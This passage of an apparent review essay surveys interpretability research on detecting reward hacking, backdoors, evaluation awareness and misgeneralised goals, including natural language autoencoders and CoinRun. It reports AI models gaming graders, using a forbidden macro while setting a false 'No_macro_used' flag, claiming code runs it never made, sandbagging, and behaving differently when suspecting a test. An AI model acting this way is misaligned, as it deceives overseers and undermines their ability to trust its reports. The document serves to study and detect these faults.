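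The new method also scored a perfect 1.0 on quirky addition, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers used only the names Alice and Bob and kept the test questions as easy as the trusted ones, which left in the two helpful clues that Johnston and colleagues had removed. Addition was also already one of Johnston and colleagues' easiest tasks.

Haselhorst and colleagues again use a second model, but it doesn't have to be a version of the suspect model from before the problem arose. They train a public model that they assume is clean to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's usual computation, but isn't trained on behaviour that those prompts never trigger. The researchers then rank 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the two models still differ on them.

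In one test model, a user's obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered a quotation from the villain Voldemort. A group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts, so an investigator could get close to the trigger without guessing it. In another model, which hid its ability on multiple-choice questions, the multiple-choice group stood out even more, by almost 13 standard deviations.

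Haselhorst and colleagues got weaker results for behaviour that no researchers had planted as a test. They looked for censorship, which people already suspected, in two Chinese models. Prompts on politically sensitive topics scored 5 standard deviations above ordinary ones for Qwen2.5, but only 0.9 for DeepSeek. The researchers had also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which matters most for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The group about automated grading ranked first out of 518, but almost all of that model's extra training had involved grading, so the ranking may reflect only the subject of that training.

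In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking, which is getting a high score through a loophole without doing the task. In their maths test, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. Some models used it while writing out plausible working. For each solution, the researchers computed the change to the model's weights that would make it more likely to write that solution, then clustered the solutions into two groups based on these changes. A language model that didn't know the loophole read 16 solutions from each group and judged which group was cheating.

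Early in training, this method gave an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for clustering activations. It isn't strictly anomaly detection, since there is no trusted set and the language model was told to look for some kind of cheating. But nobody had to describe the loophole or label examples of it beforehand.

Anomaly scores can also supplement a detector for familiar dangers. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which are classifiers that screen for unsafe behaviour, on unfamiliar kinds of failure. Adding two anomaly scores, the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how surprising the text was, raised the average share of failures caught by 7 percentage points. On some tests, including insecure code and deception when calling software functions, every method caught less than 20% of failures.

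### Detectors that learn from examples

Detectors trained on examples of reward hacking score much higher. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained classifiers to distinguish a normal model's activations from those of a model they had deliberately trained to hack. The classifiers also worked on models trained on a mix of normal and hacking data.

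In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained a monitor on a coding model's activations before that model had learned to cheat. The activations were recorded as the model read examples of cheating and honest solutions written by another language model. After further training made the coding model cheat, the unchanged monitor identified the cheating tokens with an AUROC of 0.995. This result is useful for failures that somebody has anticipated, but it can't be compared with the scores above because the monitor learned what to look for from the examples.

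Such a detector may do much worse on a fault unlike the examples it was trained on. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would also pick out Bob's mistakes. It averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

### A fault that counts as normal

Anomaly detection assumes that the trusted inputs are free of the problem. Checking that the model answers them correctly doesn't establish this, because it can reach a correct answer through a shortcut. If a fifth of the trusted horse pictures carry the photographer's tag and the classifier relies on it, then relying on the tag counts as normal, and a new tagged picture won't stand out. Clustering the heatmaps could still separate the tagged pictures, since it doesn't assume that any of the pictures are clean.

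Even a little contamination of the trusted set can make detection worse. Lyons Keenan and colleagues added pictures with an attacker's trigger to the trusted set of an image classifier. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of one version of their method fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect, so the drop came from the detector learning to treat this particular mechanism as normal.

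Wang, Pham and colleagues, who did not use a trusted set, had a related problem. Their F1 score dropped to 0.16 once more than 90% of the correct maths solutions came from the loophole. Their algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so it no longer separated the cheating solutions from the few honest ones. An investigator who first examined the model after training would have found it in roughly that state.

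A learned goal could be just as hard to detect. An anomaly detector misses flattery that runs through all the trusted conversations, just as a comparison of two models misses flattery they share. The Alignment Research Center's dishonest model is a more hopeful case because its behaviour changes. Its goal stays the same, but leads it to answer honestly at first and lie later. A detector might catch that change, but it would have nothing unusual to flag during the honest period, when finding the goal would be most useful.

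## Can activations be put into words without asking a question first?

Researchers need to name clusters of heatmaps, dictionary features and flagged outputs before they can test them, and they often use a language model to do it. Some have also trained language models to take in an activation directly and describe it in English.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. In one demonstration, a model played a game in which it gave hints about a secret word, "tree", without writing it. An oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game from that model's activations.

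An oracle learns from questions with known answers. For example, researchers tell a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record its activations during the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the assistant is doing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. A correct answer in a test may therefore show nothing about the model that a reader couldn't have worked out from the conversation.

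The bigger problem in a search for the unexpected is that somebody has to think of the question, just as somebody has to write a concept list. The question also gives the oracle something to build a false answer around. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. When the researchers asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about a memorable brand name. Their main proposal is a method that uses no questions.

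### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the result is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the activation's information. Each training step works like this:

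1. Record the activation $h$ that the original model computes at one layer for one token, and scale it to length one.
2. Insert $h$ into a fixed prompt for the verbaliser, in the place where a token's own list of numbers would normally go. The verbaliser writes a few short passages, $z$.
3. Give $z$ to the reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. A simple learned transformation of its activation at the last token gives the reconstruction $\hat{h}$.
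4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, and give the verbaliser the reward

$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it samples its words one at a time, and gradients can't pass back through the sampling. For the open models, the researchers sampled several descriptions of each activation and trained the verbaliser to make the better-scoring ones more likely.

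The reward doesn't require the text to be readable English, or even to relate to the activation's content. An unaltered copy of the model also writes nonsense at first, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stopped. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from this style. Without the warm start, some early runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

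Although there is no concept list, the descriptions start out as one language model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start usually reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

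The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. The verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so explaining every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### English questions and Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anyone reading the answers could see this, but not why it happened.

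In one such conversation, the explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. They mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the only obvious clue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then searched the explanations of five transcripts, each with a different language, for language names. The explanations consistently mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model began to write in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

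This pattern made the researchers suspect that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They looked for such data and found it. A model trained on these pairs could learn the shortcut of searching English text for faint signs of another native language, which works because of this confound in the data.

The behaviour was already known, but its cause seems to have been a surprise. The check also didn't rely on the autoencoder, although retraining the model without the faulty data would have been a stronger test. An engineer might have thought to search for English prompts with Russian answers anyway, but the explanations gave the researchers a reason to do it. It's hard to think of a question that would have led an oracle to the same observation.

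The autoencoder helped in a similar way in another case from the same audit. Automated tests had already shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then reused that answer. A separate analysis, which traced the influence of sparse dictionary features on the answer, supported this.

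### A forbidden macro and a false flag

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task with an instruction not to use macros. It used one anyway, and its script set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Both the macro and the false statement were visible in the script.

The autoencoder's explanations added an apparent motive. They described the model reasoning about somebody who would grade the work, and treated the variable as a trick to mislead that grader. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning or answer. The motive is closer to a learned goal than the Russian answers are, because a model could mislead graders in many different tasks. But a suspicious reader of the script might have guessed the same motive, and this case has no equivalent of the faulty training data to confirm it.

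Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied grader awareness further in a toy experiment with Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number with this line in the prompt, and always gave an odd one without it. The model never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations did.

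The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z)$$

Here AR stands for the reconstructor. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did when the researchers steered it with a random direction. This is decent evidence that the explanation captured something that affected the choice, especially since the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

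### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Researchers already knew that models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. The autoencoder let them look for the same suspicion when a model doesn't write about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to explain the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and a language model checked each explanation for signs of an evaluation. They counted a transcript if at least one explanation showed such signs. Because they used the autoencoder to detect one concept they had chosen, the result isn't a discovery in the sense that finding the faulty training data was.

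Requiring only one positive out of 50 makes small error rates matter. If the checker wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would flag

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of all transcripts. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement, gives rates of 26% for a popular coding benchmark and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding.

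Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved when it should:

- **Real use.** The rate was below 1% on ordinary conversations with Claude. It was 4% on coding sessions, where both flagged transcripts were about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
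- **Realistic prompts.** When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder detected suspicion less often than the model wrote about being tested. The fifty tokens sampled from several thousand rarely fell in the relevant sentences, and even the explanations for tokens right next to those sentences didn't mention a test. The rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but a low rate doesn't rule out suspicion.

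### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, applied the method again, this time to tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5% of them, the explanations indicated awareness of a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. Anthropic calls this preliminary and thinks the true rate may be higher. It could also be lower, because Anthropic sampled 50 tokens per episode, as before. If one positive token was enough to count an episode, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand tokens would produce about the same figure.

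Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a more open-ended search, which the company had also used for Claude Opus 5. A language model with access to an autoencoder read transcripts and looked for places where the autoencoder's explanations differed from what the model under study had written. Another step grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

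In one transcript, the model had no way to run code but, comparing two strategies for a game, wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The explanations at those tokens described the experiment as invented. A careful reader could have caught the false claim without the explanations, but they are evidence that it wasn't an innocent mistake. In another transcript, the model gave sensible support to a dependent user over many simulated months, while the explanations correctly described the conversation as synthetic and under evaluation.

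Anthropic found no sign of a significant misalignment problem in these results. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and behavioural monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. The search was not limited to particular kinds of problem, but it mostly covered transcripts where something already looked wrong.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a November post, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, an investigator using unspecified interpretability tools linked the model's internal suspicion that it was being tested to something it did. cheema complains that the card gives little indication of which way the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

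### Themes and invented details

The explanations contain many false statements. One explanation of a couplet about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations' claims against the original passages. Broad claims, such as that a text was about Korean historical records, were right more often than claims about particular people, sources or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens. The proportion of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

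The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the explanations and give little weight to single details. This is sensible, but it can miss shortcuts, because a shortcut is often a detail. For example, readers could easily dismiss a photographer's tag as made up if it were mentioned only once.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether the reconstruction depends on the details in an explanation. Using a public autoencoder for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is an underestimate, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, rewording whole explanations did little damage to the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction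 seems to depend mainly on the gist.

Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories with fully known content. In all five standard runs, the two halves developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. Their test might miss this kind of code, because a wrong word could keep its private meaning in translation. Dingeto's remedy is to train the original model so that chosen content stays easy to read from its activations, but this requires someone to choose the content beforehand.

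*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested rewarding the verbaliser for true claims. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the explanations considerably more accurate. When the reward was used throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by becoming vague.

They also found that a better reconstruction doesn't always mean a more useful explanation. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written.

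Their best evidence for the method comes from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked it to identify the age group or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written. It was usually more accurate when given explanations of its own activations than when given the text. The explanations therefore revealed information that the model had picked up but didn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an autoencoder may have less to add with a stronger model.

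### Choosing a layer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In a test model with a planted goal of exploiting errors in its reward, the descriptions from an autoencoder at that depth covered individual habits but not the goal behind them. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained just before the middle included the goal and helped auditing agents find it. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had located the relevant feature there. Somebody searching for an unknown goal wouldn't have that information, and training an autoencoder for every layer would be very expensive.

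Bazzani and Mossing give the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once. This helped with models trained to conceal a secret word. In some of these models, the word was clearer in early layers.

The choice of layer may also explain why steering is unreliable. In the couplet about the carrot, Opus 4.6 seemed to plan the "rabbit" rhyme in advance, like the model studied with dictionary features. The researchers edited the explanation at the end of the first line so that it referred to a mouse, then steered with the difference, as they had with the reward. This worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, including one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". In the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, replacing the activation outright consistently produced "mouse" when the autoencoder was trained at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

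### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) that the problem is more fundamental than invented details. A description only has to identify an activation for the activation to be rebuilt from it, so the description can be wrong about what the activation does.

They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first names words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and the second describes the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the score. But an investigator of learned goals cares about the second part.

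Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims from explanations hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that all those claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what a state does. False claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards wording that is close to the right activation, whether or not it is true.

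They raise a similar objection to the evaluation-awareness results. A state that represented artificial-looking prompts or a benchmark's format would also respond to steering and realistic rewrites. The three checks show that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that it is a belief about being tested. Changing "reward" to "penalty" might also work like a new instruction in the prompt, which would not show that the original state was a belief about rewards.

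Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using explanations as hypotheses and checking them by other means, and they never treated the reconstruction score as proof. Šekrst and Geld reply that those other means are missing where they matter most, because nobody has a known correct answer to check against when looking for a hidden goal in a production model. This seems right about the macro case, but less so about the Russian answers, where the researchers could look for the faulty data without knowing what the model's internal state meant.

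The critics would keep the method but report the two kinds of claim separately, publish the error rate for claims that can be checked, and test a sample of the others by intervention. An investigator would edit the claim about what a state does and rebuild the activation. If the activation doesn't change, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, she can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

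Bazzani and Mossing's paper appeared a month later. It doesn't cite the critique, but one of its tests is relevant to it. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error. A language model then had to make the same judgment from the explanation alone. Its performance stopped improving after 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method raised it substantially.

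They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which found that several methods based on activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. If they are right, more accurate reconstructions won't help answer such questions, and investigators will have to make the edit and run the model again.

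## Why is a learned goal harder to find than a shortcut?

Lapuschkin and colleagues' Atari Pinball network, mentioned earlier, scored endlessly by nudging the table. After the network had trained for a long time, their heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers.

The network first moved the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times, which earns an extra ball. Icons at the bottom of the screen count these passes, and the heatmaps highlighted the icons during the count. After the fourth pass, the heatmaps highlighted another pipe at the top left, and the network bounced the ball through that one indefinitely. It never nudged hard enough to trigger the game's tilt penalty.

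The paper's main text presents the heatmaps as the clue that led the researchers to this strategy, but its appendix starts with the odd style of play and then uses heatmaps to analyse it. It's therefore hard to tell how much the heatmaps contributed, and anyone watching a game could have noticed that the flippers never moved. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use such heatmaps for game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often unfalsifiable. They recommend using heatmaps to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it.

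The other famous case is CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. The agents played well. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

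An agent that ignores the coin still gets it fairly often by accident, so the raw score can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels, and it got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean the trained agent was better at staying alive.

The Pinball network did what its reward encouraged, but the reward didn't capture how people expect the game to be played. In CoinRun the reward was sound, giving ten points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The agent learned to run right because that had always led to the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to bring about the wrong outcome.

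### What attribution revealed in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already examined an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun. Its network produced a policy, which gave a probability for each action, and a value function, which estimated the agent's chance of finishing the level. The researchers computed attributions from a middle layer to the value function, then split them into a few recurring patterns with the same kind of factorisation that Vitry and colleagues later used on birds. The patterns had obvious names, such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". Coins usually raised the value estimate, and hazards usually lowered it.

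To check this, they edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw pattern. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the agent used the pattern to avoid buzzsaws. It must have had other ways of detecting them, because the unedited agent lost even more levels (32.20%) when the buzzsaws were invisible.

A reader of this analysis would probably have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the coin. But when researchers moved the coin, the published network also ran past it, although the new levels came from a slightly different version of the game.

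The coin pattern was real, but every level ended with both a coin and a long wall. Hilton and colleagues noticed that this made the attributions hard to interpret. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, the network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total on ordinary levels, and we can't predict from either where the agent will go when the coin and the wall are far apart.

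Langosco and colleagues compared their agent's value estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimates, which were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. They then made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. If the agent had been seeking the places its value function rated most highly, it would have stopped just before the wall.

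The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the value function had learned to assign high value to the wall. An investigator who understood the value function perfectly would still have misidentified the goal behind the agent's behaviour. To settle the question, somebody had to think of testing the agent with a permeable wall.

### A cue is in the input, but a goal shows in choices

A photographer's tag covers particular pixels, so researchers can cut it out or paste it onto a picture of a car. They can't do this with an agent's goal of moving right, because no particular pixels represent it. The goal shows up only when someone compares what the agent does across many levels, and a heatmap explains one decision at a time. Most of those decisions also have a sensible local explanation, such as jumping because there is a buzzsaw ahead.

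Langosco and colleagues showed this with a game in which an agent collects keys and earns a reward only for using them to open chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory. An attribution for a single training step might have highlighted a key, but this wouldn't have revealed the agent's goal, because an agent trying to open chests would also move towards keys.

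It can also be unclear how to describe a goal. In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. "Find yellow things" describes this better than "find lines", but both goals fit the training mazes equally well. Langosco and colleagues call the agent's choice a failure only if it was meant to collect lines.

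A description that fits nearly all of an agent's play can still predict the rest wrongly. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a Breakout network that beat human players and seemed to be pursuing a high score. Late in the game, if it lost a ball while its paddle was off to one side, it kept trying to move the paddle further into the wall and never served the next ball. The game continued only when the software chose a random action. Someone who thought the network's goal was to get a high score would have predicted that it would serve.

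### Two goals can produce the same behaviour

Probability theory makes the difficulty more precise. Suppose $R_1$ is the goal of reaching the right-hand end and $R_2$ is the goal of reaching the coin. If $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability of observing behaviour $\tau$ from an agent with goal $R$, then Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid \tau)}{P(R_2 \mid \tau)} = \frac{p(\tau \mid R_1)}{p(\tau \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

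Both goals lead to the same behaviour on the training levels, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and an investigator's odds stay the same no matter how many of these levels she watches.

Now suppose she moves the coin, and an agent seeking the coin would miss it in 5% of levels while an agent running right would miss it in 45%. Each miss multiplies the odds that the agent is running right by 9. Each level in which the agent gets the coin multiplies the odds that it is seeking the coin by only $0.95/0.55 \approx 1.7$, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. A few levels with the coin moved give her more evidence than any number with the coin in its original place, but she has to know to vary the coin's position.

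Langosco and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formal definition. They compare how well an agent's behaviour fits a range of possible goals with how well it fits a range of policies that have no goal. In a small grid world, the comparison correctly classified an agent that headed for the wrong square as goal-directed, and an agent that had only memorised a route as not goal-directed. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible.

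Once somebody knows about the ambiguity, a surprisingly small change to training can fix it. Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. The maze agents needed more variation. They kept using location as a guide until researchers placed the cheese randomly within quite a large region at the top right of the maze.

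Language models have a version of this problem that more varied training may not fix. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that does what its developers intend with one that does whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The two models act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. New training tasks don't reveal a difference either, as long as the second model correctly predicts what the grader rewards.

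There may also be more than two candidate goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. An investigator who ruled out the intended goal would therefore still have to tell several others apart.

### Does a goal have a place in the network?

A network that relies on a photographer's tag has to detect the tag somewhere, so its activations should differ between pictures with and without one. A learned goal may not produce such a difference. In CoinRun, Hilton and colleagues found readable features mostly in the third of five convolutional layers, and these represented objects on the screen. Higher layers, which are closer to the choice of action, seemed to contain mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. A tendency to run right might just be a general bias towards one button,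 in which case no direction in the activations would represent "the end of the level".

The evidence can also depend on when researchers look. Heatmaps from the Pinball network highlighted the icons during the first four passes but not afterwards, so a sample from one part of the game would have missed half of the strategy. When language models work for long periods, their goals may also change. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that this can happen gradually and affect behaviour only subtly.

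A goal may consist of many separate habits. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal representation of reward. For example, a coding model might have learned to skip difficult tests. The Diplomacy agents' duplicate diary entries could be part of a goal or just repetition. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a test model with the planted goal of exploiting biases in reward models. An investigator could list many of such a model's habits without seeing what they have in common.

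The opposing view is that models, especially capable ones, represent some goals explicitly. A model that has to satisfy thousands of graders would do better with one general idea of what graders reward than with a separate habit for each. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence for this from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and this distinction grew during training. Steering against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

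This goes beyond the grader awareness found with natural language autoencoders, because steering changed the model's behavior. But the reward could also have fallen because steering made the model worse at its tasks in general. And a model can use information about a grader without having the grader's approval as its goal, just as the CoinRun agent used information about buzzsaws.

The evidence would be stronger if an investigator found a direction in one kind of task and could use it to redirect the model's choices in very different tasks without impairing its skills. In CoinRun, such an edit would make the agent go to the coin wherever it was and dodge obstacles as well as before. Hilton and colleagues' buzzsaw edit was similarly precise, but it impaired the agent's ability to see a hazard and didn't change where the agent was trying to go.

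### Reading the reward instead of the policy

If a goal is hard to find inside a model, an investigator could instead look for a reward function that explains the model's behaviour and try to interpret that. For chatbots, the reward used in training usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human judgments to score answers.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the reward model itself more readable. They trained a sparse dictionary on activations from halfway through a language model, discarded the later layers, and computed the score directly from the dictionary's features:

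$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its learned weight. One feature with a positive weight responded to ethical considerations, and another to calculations and programming. A developer can change a weight without affecting answers in which that feature is inactive.

Reading the reward might reveal that it encourages the wrong thing, as in Pinball. It wouldn't have helped with CoinRun, where it would only have confirmed that the coin was worth ten points. In a case like CoinRun, the investigator needs to know what reward the trained model behaves as if it were pursuing.

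Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to reconstruct it by comparing a model's answers before and after training on human preferences. They assume that training changes the probability of an answer $\tau$ to a prompt $x$ in this way:

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{before}}(\tau \mid x)\, e^{R(x,\tau)/\beta}$$

$R$ is the reward, $\beta$ measures how strongly training kept the model close to its earlier version, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer that became much more likely must therefore have a high reward. With $\beta = 1$, if two answers were equally likely before training and one is now 7.4 times as likely as the other, its reward is higher by $\ln 7.4 \approx 2$. The method then has three steps:

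1. For each prompt, collect one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one. Train a network to give the trained model's answer the highest score. $Z(x)$ cancels out in this comparison, so nobody has to compute it.
2. Train a sparse dictionary on the activations just before the score, which splits every score into contributions from individual features.
3. Take a small set of answers already known to exploit the reward, and flag features that add to the score on these answers and contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual.

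Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five reward models they had chosen themselves, so they knew the true scores. The rank correlation between reconstructed and true scores was 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the original models 46% to 49% of the time, so the two were nearly indistinguishable.

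The flagged features detected exploitative answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simpler scores such as answer length. For models that had learned to write too much, the 22 flagged features included restatement and unnecessary caveats. Penalising flagged features during further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

These are good results for repairing a known fault, but Beigi and colleagues overstate them when they write that the method finds such patterns "without being told what to look for". The known examples in step 3 provide that information. The researchers list as a limitation that the method needs about 100 to 500 such examples and is therefore less applicable to unanticipated behaviour.

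An investigator could skip step 3 and read the features that contribute most to the reconstructed reward. That would be closer to discovery, but like any comparison between two models, it would miss a goal that both models share.

Several reward functions can also explain the same behaviour, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. They need only one that accounts for the change in behaviour, which is reasonable if the aim is to correct that change. But a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end would explain an agent's behaviour on the CoinRun training levels equally well, and splitting either reward into features wouldn't show which goal the agent had learned.

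### Testing a goal that somebody already suspects

The problem is easier if somebody has a particular goal in mind, because she can then create a situation in which that goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this for reward-seeking in July 2026.

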